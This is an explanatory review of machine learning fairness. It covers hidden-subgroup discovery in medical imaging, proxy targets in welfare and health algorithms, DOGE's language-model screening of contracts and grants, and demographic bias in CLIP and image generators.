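Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, tried to recover hidden subclasses and then improve the model's performance on them. They trained a network on coarse labels and clustered the images within each class. Ordinary clustering often missed small groups, so their software made more clusters than it needed and then discarded the spurious ones. They compared the results with subclass labels withheld from the network.

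| Hidden subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 8s among digits from 5 to 9 | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Water birds photographed on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Men among blond celebrities | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Benign skin lesions that needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |

Recall is the share of the subclass in the best-matching cluster, and precision is the share of that cluster that belonged to the subclass. The clustering reached these figures in at least 70% of training runs. The best-matching cluster for blond men held 88% of them, but six out of seven pictures in it showed someone else. When the researchers clustered the same photographs with a different network trained on a large general collection, precision rose to 0.93 and recall fell to 0.68. The difference was still present in the pictures, but the network trained to answer "blond" or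 "not blond" did not represent it in a form that clustering could easily find.

The researchers then trained a new network to reduce its error on whichever cluster it handled worst. Accuracy on the lowest-scoring subclass of the celebrity photographs rose from 40.3% to 53.7%. Accuracy reached 87.3% when the clusters came from the general network, and 89.3% when the true subclass labels were used instead of clusters.

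Nearly half of the benign lesions in the skin images had been photographed with a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to recognise as benign. The model's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 without the patched images, and 0.875 when the benign images were limited to lesions that had needed a biopsy. Clustering found the biopsy group in most runs without using any biopsy information. Retraining left the AUC for that group almost unchanged, at 0.876, and training with the true subclass labels did no better. Sohoni and colleagues distinguish between subclasses that are hard to classify because they are rare and those that are hard to classify because they closely resemble the opposite class. Giving more weight to a rare subclass can help, but extra weight does not help when the images lack the evidence to distinguish a subclass from the opposite class.

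They also give a reason to expect that harmful differences leave some trace in a network's representations. If a network represented two subclasses identically, it would be equally accurate on both, so a gap in accuracy means that their representations differ at least a little. This reasoning does not apply to lost distinctions that cause no errors. A network using the single label "pneumonia" could recognise bacterial and viral cases equally well and hold no information about which is which, although a doctor needs to know before prescribing antibiotics.

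### Subgroup discovery in 2025 and 2026

Patient records often lack the detail needed to compare groups in the conventional way. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that fewer than 4% of the medical AI devices approved in the US come with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% report results by age group. Recent methods therefore look for groups in the medical images.

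The same team had tested one such method a year earlier. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) described each image using features from a general-purpose vision model and the predictions of the medical model under examination. Software then sorted the images into 15 groups without using diagnoses or patient records. To check the method against a known answer, the team added two artificial marks to chest X-rays and made both more common on images with the disease. The software's groups revealed the larger performance gap, which was caused by a fake hospital tag, while comparing images with and without the other mark did not.

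On real skin images, the method found a group of 738 lesions on which the classifier was right only 5% of the time. Only 17 were malignant, so nearly all the errors must have been false alarms. No comparison by age, sex or the recorded features of the lesions had exposed such a failure.

In the 2026 study, Bissoto and colleagues applied the method to a model that detects enlarged hearts, using 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. The model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 groups the method discovered, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by the records. They conclude that the method exposes failures that ordinary comparisons miss.

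That comparison favors the discovered groups because the model's own predictions helped define them. The group with 61% accuracy consists of images to which the model gave high scores. In that group, the model found 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the other images, as expected if it answered "enlarged" almost every time. Three of the 15 groups are defined partly by having mostly positive predictions. Without them, accuracy ranges from 83% to 92%, a narrower range than the records gave. A cluster of false alarms is still worth knowing about, but finding one is different from finding a kind of patient for whom the model performs poorly.

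Some of the groups point to a possible cause. One of the least accurate groups was linked to pacemakers, which earlier annotators had marked on only 200 of the test images. Others remain unexplained. The descriptions of 7 of the 15 groups include the word "unknown", even though the collection records more than 80 facts about its patients and images. In two groups with similar descriptions, the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected differed by 24 percentage points, although one of those figures is very uncertain.

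*Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids unexplained groups by choosing the categories first. Its system, CAPRA, estimates properties such as the patient's age band or the image quality from the image itself. It uses a small set of images with real records to measure how reliable each estimate is. For eye photographs, most of the benefit came once 2% to 5% of the images had such records. The largest accuracy gaps were between age bands for eye photographs and between parts of the body for skin lesions, so a list of subgroups that works for one kind of image may miss the largest gap in another. CAPRA's results are easier for a doctor to interpret, but like the experts who complete a label scheme, it can report only on properties that somebody thought to include.

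Discovered groups can also guide training. Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, clustered medical images by appearance and trained models to perform evenly across the clusters instead of across sexes or age bands. This avoids combining demographic categories, which leaves fewer samples in each group because even two sexes and four age bands make eight groups. With the most successful training method, the average AUC of the worst-served demographic group rose from 0.851 to 0.869, and the average gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 0.082 to 0.067. One of the other methods produced a larger gap.

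Masroor and colleagues also prove that good performance on every cluster guarantees good performance on every demographic group, provided that each group is made up of whole clusters. In their skin images, every cluster contained both men and women, so the guarantee does not apply there, and the evidence for the method is the measured improvements. To measure them, the researchers still needed records of the patients' age, sex and skin type.

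## Decisions about care, benefits and public money, 2019–2026

A coarse diagnosis still names a disease, but models that help officials ration care or money often predict something less directly related to their purpose, such as a patient's bills or the result of a past investigation. As a result, these models can disadvantage people even when every label in the data is accurate.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

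American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used software product at a large academic hospital, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

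The software turned a year of each patient's insurance claims into a single risk score. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The software did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059, so a fairness check based on cost would have shown little bias. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score.

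The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including transport, work commitments, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Because the scheme used one number for both need and spending, the software would give a seriously ill person who got little treatment the same score as a healthier person who saw doctors often.

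To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation relied on patients' actual illnesses, which real software would have to predict. The researchers therefore also trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target variable. Black patients made up 14.1% of those above the 97th percentile when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year.

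The patients whom the illness model ranked highest accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, so a hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients would do worse with the illness model. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programme partly aims to save money and the whole industry predicted cost too. Counting chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

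The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data and confirmed that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Working with the researchers, it found that a score combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced this difference in illness by 84%.

### Rotterdam's fraud label

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1, and the city referred the top 10% for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code through freedom-of-information requests. The city also accidentally released training data that was hidden in the code of some charts. Lighthouse published its findings with the magazine WIRED in 2023.

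The model learned from data on people the city had investigated and labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes" label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules, so someone who forgot to report a new flatmate could receive the same label as someone who hid income, and the model could not learn the difference.

The city told Lighthouse Reports that it wanted to discover changes in people's circumstances quickly, so that no one would receive too much or too little money for long. Combining mistakes with fraud in one label makes sense for that purpose, but "unreported change" would have been a more accurate name. Some referrals led only to a document check, while others led to home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Small errors sometimes led to benefit cuts or demands for large repayments.

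The model had 315 input variables, including caseworkers' opinions of the people they dealt with and comments on their physical appearance. Each of its 500 decision trees applied up to nine tests to a person's values for these variables. Software has to convert a caseworker's note into a value before a tree can test it.

In one of Lighthouse Reports' experiments, the lack of comments in fields such as "attitude" slightly raised the score of a fictional migrant worker. People with weak Dutch were less likely to have such comments. The model therefore responded to whether a caseworker had written anything. A value that records only this is the same for "polite and keen to work" as for "rude and late", and it omits circumstances such as whether the person had just received bad news.

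Another variable was a code for the person's language, from a list of 265 languages. Many people had the code 0, and the city admitted it did not know what 0 meant. The model used the code anyway, and people with a 0 were overrepresented in the high-risk group.

To measure the effect of language skills, Lighthouse made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone had poor Dutch and one in which everyone had good Dutch. The model flagged 2.2 times as many people in the poor-Dutch copy. It flagged more than five times as many people when Lighthouse gave everyone the characteristics of a migrant mother as when it made everyone a single Dutch man. The model ranked Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whom the city had investigated repeatedly, as high-risk (Lighthouse Reports, 2023).

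These experiments show what raised a score, but not whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others. The city withheld the fraud labels, so Lighthouse could not check who had broken the rules. The training data is another reason to doubt the model, because age had by far the most influence on the score, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.

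Rotterdam's evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. Random checks found breaches in about 21% of cases. If "accurate" means the share of checks that found a breach, about 32 of every 100 people the model flagged had broken a rule. The city changed the variables four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It accepted Lighthouse's findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

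### "Munchable" contracts

In March 2025, software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a tool that used language models to sort contracts for the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs 170 hospitals. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, obtained the code, the prompts and the list of contracts that the tool flagged.

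The tool used OpenAI models in two passes. In the first, a model extracted details such as a contract's value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's term for one that the department could cancel. Both passes used only the first 10,000 characters of the document, or about 2,500 words. The prompt instructed the model to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that the department's own staff could do, but it included nothing about whether they had the time or skill to do it.

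ProPublica's analysis of the prompts describes several kinds of error. In one case, the model flagged contracts for internet service because an internet connection is "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". This was a fair reading of the instructions. The fault lay in the category, because the prompt classed as indirect some services that hospitals need to keep treating patients.

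Another contract paid for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients safely. The model filled in every field as "not found", then treated the contract as one for administrative services and labelled it munchable. "Not enough information" would have been a correct answer, but the tool's only categories were munchable and not munchable.

The model also misread contract values, putting about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each when some were worth as little as $35,000. A more capable model given the whole document would probably make fewer such errors, but it would still have to guess what counted as direct care.

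The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. The overlap does not prove that the tool caused the cancellations. The department replied that its own experts and senior staff review each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Lavingia also said that people made the final decisions, and added, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

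Outsiders still cannot tell how often the label determined whether a contract was cancelled. ProPublica later reported that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee had counted 655 cancelled contracts and said the department's own lists were incomplete. Two senators asked the department's inspector general to investigate, partly because of the AI tool.

### Yes or no for humanities grants

DOGE also used a chatbot to review grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency that funds scholars, museums and archives. A lawsuit made the records public, and Judge McMahon (2026) described the process in detail in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

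President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". The agency's staff rated each grant's connection to these subjects as low, medium, high or not applicable. Justin Fox was one of two DOGE employees assigned to the agency. According to ACLS (2026), one of the organisations that sued, he then marked all the grants that staff had flagged as involving DEI, whether the connection was weak or strong.

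Fox used ChatGPT to look for more grants to cancel among those that staff had rated not applicable. He submitted 1,162 short descriptions with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and stay under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

The president's order targeted grants that "provide or advance" DEI, but the prompt covered any relation to DEI at all. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs, which concerns an ethnic group but need not promote any American diversity policy. A prompt this broad makes even a literally true answer nearly useless for carrying out the order.

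Other answers were hard to defend under any definition of DEI. McMahon cites a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. ChatGPT's explanation for that one mentioned only plastics, officials and waste before ending with "#DEI". ChatGPT also found "inclusivity" in a plan to digitise old medical books with movable flaps. Rogelberg (2026), in *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*, reported that ChatGPT had flagged a museum's heating and air-conditioning system.

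In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Katalin Balog, a philosopher writing a book about consciousness, said she had taken leave from teaching because her grant required it. She lost the rest of the money partway through the year.

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, had asked Fox to spare any grant whose "DEI rationale" showed no connection to DEI. Fox and his colleague Nate Cavanaugh refused, and they spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". A "no" from ChatGPT therefore seems to have done little to protect a grant, and many of the grants would probably have ended even without ChatGPT.

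The government argued in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion, according to SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected*. On 7 May 2026 she ruled that the cancellations were unconstitutional and that DOGE had no authority to make them. By the end of June the agency had begun restoring the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026).

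### Would officials have done the same?

People who had to use the same categories might have made many of the same decisions as the software. A direct test would give officials the same text, question and permitted answers as the software. Nobody ran such a test in these four cases, but each case offers some evidence.

Doctors at the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied saw information from patients' records as well as the risk score, so they did not have to rely on the score alone. Of the patients who joined the care programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily explain the difference. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore did little to correct the software, although eligibility rules and patients' own choices also affected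 who joined.

Rotterdam officials also chose people to investigate from anonymous tips and through themed searches. A themed search could cover all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood, a cruder profile than the model's 315 variables. The model covered more people because it could score every recipient in the city each year, but it also made the reason for an investigation harder to discover. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED noted that government-backed auditors criticised the city because people could not find out whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city also selected some people at random, which avoided profiling and, by the city's own figures, would have found about two-thirds as many breaches as the model.

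Automation made the least difference to the humanities grants. Before Fox used ChatGPT, he had searched the descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot" and compiled a list called "Craziest Grants", which included a virtual-reality project about Native American sites. Speed was not essential either, since one person spending five minutes on each description could have read all 1,162 in about two and a half weeks.

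ChatGPT gave a written reason for each answer, which made the spreadsheet look like the product of a review. McDonald received the spreadsheet without knowing where the reasons came from. The agency's staff had seen no connection to DEI in the grants that Fox gave to ChatGPT, but they had four ratings to choose from and knew the agency's work. Those advantages may explain their better judgement as much as their being human does.

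Scale mattered much more for the veterans' contracts, because the department has 76,000 of them. One person spending 20 minutes on each would need more than 12 years of full-time work to review them all, and the president had allowed 30 days. Yet the department had already limited human judgement before Lavingia arrived. Staff who wanted to save a contract had to justify it in one sentence of no more than 255 characters, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to reply.

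Even under those conditions, an employee who knows what a ceiling lift does can object to its cancellation, or phone a ward to ask, but the tool could do neither. It also applied the same vague phrase to every document, and nearly all its justifications mentioned "direct patient care". A group of officials would have interpreted the phrase differently from one another, so some would have spared the internet contracts.

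Uniform errors are easier to correct, because a programmer can change one line and run the tool again. But ProPublica found that the only clarifications in this prompt based on past mistakes dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag.

Software can also leave a better record than an official's private judgement. Obermeyer and colleagues could test another target variable because they had the hospital's data, and McMahon could read ChatGPT's answers one by one. These checks are possible only if the operator hands over the records. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none mentioning AI, and produced about 3,700 more only after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

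## Image models that learn from captions instead of fixed labels, 2021–2026

A language model could look for "munchable" contracts without labelled examples because the user described the category in a prompt. Image classifiers gained a similar ability in 2021, when OpenAI released CLIP. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) argued that a fixed set of categories limits a vision system's usefulness, because recognising anything else requires more labelled pictures. Captions seemed to avoid this problem. People had already written text for hundreds of millions of pictures online, and it mentioned far more than the 1,000 categories in ImageNet's competition. A model that learned from this text would need no label list, and its users could name any category they liked.

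In 2016 Armand Joulin and colleagues had already trained networks to predict words in the titles, descriptions and hashtags of photographs. These networks were about as useful for other tasks as networks trained on ImageNet. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, which its developers found by searching for 500,000 words and phrases. These included the synsets of WordNet, the dictionary that supplied ImageNet's categories. The developers used the synsets only as search terms, and trained CLIP on the text found with each image instead of a label.

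### How CLIP sorts pictures

CLIP has two networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns text into a list of the same length. CLIP treats the two lists as vectors and compares them by cosine similarity, which is higher the more closely the vectors point in the same direction.

During training, the software compares every picture with every caption in a batch of 32,768 pairs. It then adjusts both encoders to raise each picture's similarity to its own caption and lower its similarity to all the others. After many batches, pictures of whippets end up close to phrases about whippets, although nobody chose "whippet" as a category.

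CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, sorting images into categories named in words at the time of use, without training examples for them. A developer writes a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a cat". The text encoder processes each phrase, and the image encoder processes the picture. CLIP multiplies the similarity between the encoded picture and each encoded phrase by 100, then converts the results into probabilities with softmax, the same formula that ordinary classifiers use.

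CLIP learns from captions, but to classify an image it must still choose from a closed list of labels. Radford and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and contrasted CLIP with captioning programs, which can produce answers nobody listed.

The list of categories is now much easier to change, because a user only has to type a word. CLIP may recognise psoriasis badly, but it will return a probability for that label, as it will for "philanthropist" or "thief".

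### Adding "child" to the list

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI experiment that tested how much the choice of categories matters. It used 10,000 faces from FairFace, the dataset with seven racial labels. The possible answers combined each of the seven races with each of two genders, which made 14 categories. The researchers then added seven categories that could not be correct for a photograph of a face: three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones, such as "animal" and "chimpanzee".

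CLIP assigned these seven labels most often to children and teenagers. The researchers ran the test again with one more category, "child".

| Age | Crime-related or non-human label, first list | Same, after adding "child" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 30.3% | 2.3% |
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
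| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

An example with invented similarities shows how one word can have such a large effect. Suppose the picture is of a small boy.

| Phrase | Similarity | Probability, first list | Probability after adding "child" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo of a man | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| A photo of a woman | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| A photo of a thief | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
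| A photo of a child | 0.25 | – | 0.93 |

"Thief" is the best match in the first list because neither "man" nor "woman" fits a small boy well. Adding "child" changes the answer by giving the picture a better match, but the picture's similarity to "thief" is still 0.22. A developer who later deletes "child", or who writes a list for another purpose without thinking of children, will get the old result again.

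The remedy also helped mainly the people it described. It halved the rate for people aged 10 to 19, many of whom do not look like children, and lowered it by at most 1.3 percentage points for each older group.

CLIP's labels also differed by race. On the first list, it gave a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces and to no more than 7.6% of any other group. It gave crime-related labels to 24.9% of White faces and 16.4% of Black faces. Each face received only one label, so a face labelled "animal" could not also count as "thief". Agarwal and colleagues broke down the second run only by age, so their results don't show whether adding "child" narrowed the racial gap.

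They also tested CLIP on portraits of members of the US Congress, with a list of 300 occupations. This time they kept every label whose probability passed a threshold. At 4%, the top labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. The threshold a developer chooses therefore determines which of the model's associations users will see.

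A category can even be a person's name. Given photographs of celebrities and a list of 100 names, CLIP picked the right one 59.2% of the time, although nobody had trained it specifically to identify faces. With 1,000 names, its accuracy fell to 43.3%. Because users can name any category, they can also apply such models to tasks like surveillance, which once required a purpose-built dataset.

### What captions pass on

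OpenAI did not publish CLIP's training data, so outside researchers trained several open versions of the model on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million images with their alt text, the descriptions web pages attach to pictures. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues labelled the people in these images to find out how much of a model's bias comes from its data.

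A detection program found 276.8 million people. Gender labels became unreliable for people less than 30 pixels wide or high, so the researchers excluded them, leaving 199.9 million.

There were too many people to label by hand, so the researchers had three multimodal language models label a sample of three million as "female", "male", "mixed" (several people in one box) or "unclear". They selected 100,000 examples on which all three models agreed, or two of the three did for some of the rare "mixed" cases, and used them to train a faster classifier that labelled everyone else.

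For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories from earlier datasets: Black, East Asian, Hispanic, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They first gathered pictures whose alt text mentioned a related country or term, then again kept only those on which the three models agreed. An "unclear" category covered the rest.

Two people checked 648 of the results. On race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with them almost as closely as they agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.638, compared with 0.654). The classifier never confused "male" with "female" in this check, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden.

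About 42% of the people in the collection were labelled male and 35% female. More than half were labelled "unclear" for race. White was the largest named racial group at about 28%, four times the size of the next largest. Among images whose alt text contained any of 63 words related to crime, men's share was 57% higher than in the whole collection. The share was 51% higher for Black people, 206% higher for Middle Eastern people and 22% lower for White people.

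Girrbach and colleagues write that these figures confirm the earlier findings about CLIP. The results match on gender, since CLIP also gave crime-related labels to men more often than to women in OpenAI's test (16.5% against 9.8%). They differ on race, since CLIP gave those labels to White faces more often than to Black or Middle Eastern ones. Neither result refutes the other, because the models had different training data and some Black faces that CLIP gave non-human labels might otherwise have received crime-related ones.

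To measure how bias passes from data to models, the researchers took 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of its pictures that showed women, counting only pictures with people of a single gender. They then measured whether CLIP placed the word closer to images of women or of men. In a linear fit, the share of women accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test images. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on similar data, the figure was about 64%.

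These percentages measure how well the data predicts which words lean towards men and which towards women. They do not mean that the data caused 64% of the bias. A straight line could still fit well even if a generator turned every slight majority in its training data into a large one. The same kinds of models labelled both the training images and the generated ones, so a shared tendency, such as inferring gender from clothes, could make the two match more closely. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

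The researchers who ran the audit had to adopt their own category scheme. They labeled an individual's gender only as "female", "male" or "unclear", so they could not measure how captions treat non-binary people. Their race categories mix race with region and culture, which they call inconsistent but needed for comparison with earlier work. They say all the labels describe perceived appearance, and they release them only on request.

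Captions also leave things out. In *Explaining CLIP's Performance Disparities on Data from Blind/Low Vision Users*, Massiceti and colleagues (2024) found that the text in LAION-400M and two larger collections rarely mentions disability, and that CLIP was worse at recognising objects that disabled people use than other objects. A user can add such an object to the list of candidates, but this helps little if its name rarely appeared with a picture in the training data. In some situations, as few as five example images reduced the problem, but this requires collecting labelled pictures again.

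### What a generator draws for "a person"

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion uses an encoder like CLIP's to turn a prompt into numbers, which guide it as it converts random noise into a picture. It has no list of permitted outputs, but any face it draws must have an apparent age, skin colour and other features, so it has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Its defaults therefore matter more than a classifier's.

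For *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) generated 50 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a front-facing photo of a person" and 50 for each of 135 more specific prompts, then compared the pictures by cosine similarity. The pictures of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to those of "a man", 0.59 to "a woman" and 0.41 to "a person of nonbinary gender". They were more similar to those of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68) than to those of people from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41).

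The gap between continents is much wider than the gap between men and women. Ghosh and Caliskan calculated the similarities with CLIP, whose own biases could affect the results, but they reached similar judgements when they compared pictures by eye.

Newer commercial generators also have a narrow default. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) collected 3,200 images from the January 2026 versions of Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using the prompts "a person", "someone" and two similar phrases. More than 96% of the people looked white. Google's model produced mostly women, and OpenAI's mostly men. The gender difference suggests that developers' choices about data and training can shift a default, so it does not simply reflect what is on the web.

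*GLEaN* (2026), which describes a method for making the biases of generators visible to the public, found these associations in settings and perceived emotions as well as in appearance. It suggests that such models learn something "closer to a social ontology" than a set of separate visual features. In one of Stable Diffusion's training collections, for example, images of nurses included dolls and sexualised costumes.

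### Comparing generated people without assigning identities

Unlike people in photographs, the people in generated pictures do not exist, so they have no gender or ethnicity to check a label against. This is a problem for an auditor who wants to count the women in a set of such pictures. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) tried to measure diversity without assigning gender or ethnicity to the people pictured.

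The researchers wrote 68 prompts that combined four gender phrases ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and plain "person") with 17 ways of stating or omitting an ethnicity. Three generators, DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, produced 2,040 pictures from these prompts. Software sorted the pictures by visual similarity into 24 clusters. The researchers then generated portraits for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each portrait most resembled.

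One cluster contained 40.1% of the profession portraits. The pictures that defined it came mostly from prompts for white people and from prompts for men or people of unspecified gender. To compare the generators with the American workforce, the researchers sorted the professions into five groups by their share of women workers. They then counted the portraits in clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender phrases.

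| Professions, by share of women | Women in the US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

For professions with nearly equal numbers of men and women, DALL·E 2 drew almost only men. For professions where Black people make up 22.1% of the workforce, only 4.5% of its portraits fell into the clusters associated with the word "Black".

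Clustering avoids assigning a gender or ethnicity to each face, and it can pick up combinations of the two that separate labels would miss. But the method still relies on existing categories, starting with ethnic groups from the US census and ending with employment statistics that include only two genders. The clusters also match the categories in those statistics only loosely. Several "woman" clusters contain many pictures from "non-binary" prompts, and in one of the clusters where "Black" is a common phrase, "Southeast Asian" is even more common. The percentages are therefore better for comparing generators than for estimating how many women or Black people each one depicted.

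Luccioni and colleagues also used a captioning model to describe the portraits in free text. The model could have written "person", but 97.7% of its captions used a gendered word such as "man" or "woman", and none used "non-binary". A second model, which answered a question about each person's appearance, mentioned gender in only 45.6% of cases. Neither model was limited to a fixed list of labels, so the difference came from what each had learned to mention and the task it was given.

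### Asking for something else

Users cannot always override an image model's defaults by changing the prompt. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of three prompts for the same scene. One left a characteristic open, one asked for the stereotype and one asked for its opposite. The generator Qwen-Image drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and it still drew a man in every sampled picture when the prompt was "a woman mover helping with relocation".

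The researchers generated three pictures for each prompt and had another model judge which characteristic was visible. In some scenes, all three pictures showed the stereotype when the prompt didn't specify the characteristic. In those scenes, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time and requests for the opposite succeeded 54% of the time. The stereotype appeared in 31% of the pictures that should have shown the opposite. In scenes without such a default, both kinds of request succeeded about 38% of the time. This lower rate probably reflects characteristics that are hard to draw or recognise, but the similar success of both kinds of request supports the view that the default itself interferes with requests for the opposite.

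Dai and colleagues chose their 1,831 scenes from 4,705 candidates because Qwen-Image tended to produce the stereotype in them, so the results do not describe ordinary prompts. The gap also appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, which was not used to select the scenes. GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 also defaulted to stereotypes in these scenes, but the researchers did not test whether explicit requests could override those defaults. Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21% of the open prompts, mostly those about race, religion or profession.

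### Classifying without a list

Multimodal language models can also classify images without a fixed list of labels, by answering "What is this?" in free text. Kuchibhotla, Kancheti and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Vocabulary-Free Fine-Grained Visual Recognition in the Age of Multimodal LLMs*, define vocabulary-free recognition as predicting a category without a list of labels given in advance. They wanted to use it to distinguish closely related kinds in fields where expert labels are scarce.

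Querying a large model about every picture is slow and expensive, so one study used a large model to name the contents of a small unlabelled collection and then trained a cheaper model on those names. The training method had to allow for names that were noisy and could change from one run to the next. If the large model always misnames a species, the cheaper model will still have no correct example of it to learn from.

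Removing the list of category names from the prompt does not always improve accuracy. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compared prompts that included the names with prompts that let the model answer freely, using 31,250 ImageNet pictures with corrected labels. Software matched each free answer to the category name closest in meaning.

| Model | Accuracy with the list | Accuracy with free answers |
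|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 52.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4% | 76.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4% | 68.2% |

Much of LLaVA-OV's gain from answering freely came from the scoring. When given the list, the model often gave an answer that was not on it, which counted as wrong. When the researchers matched those answers to the nearest category too, its accuracy with the list rose to 62.8%. The remaining gain of about eight points is a fairer estimate of what free answers added. The same correction made almost no difference for InternVL3.5, which still did better with the list.

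Researchers also had to match models' free-text answers to ImageNet's categories before scoring them. If a model calls a whippet "a dog", it is correct, but ImageNet's competition categories divide dogs by breed, so the software has to match "dog" to some breed and will probably pick the wrong one. If the model answers "Italian greyhound", the answer is specific enough but names the wrong breed. A single accuracy figure counts both as errors, although they would matter very differently in a vet's clinic and in a driverless car.

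Developers can train models to give more detail. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) makes specificity part of the training objective. The right level of detail still depends on the use, and a model pushed to be specific can name the wrong breed when "dog" would have been correct.

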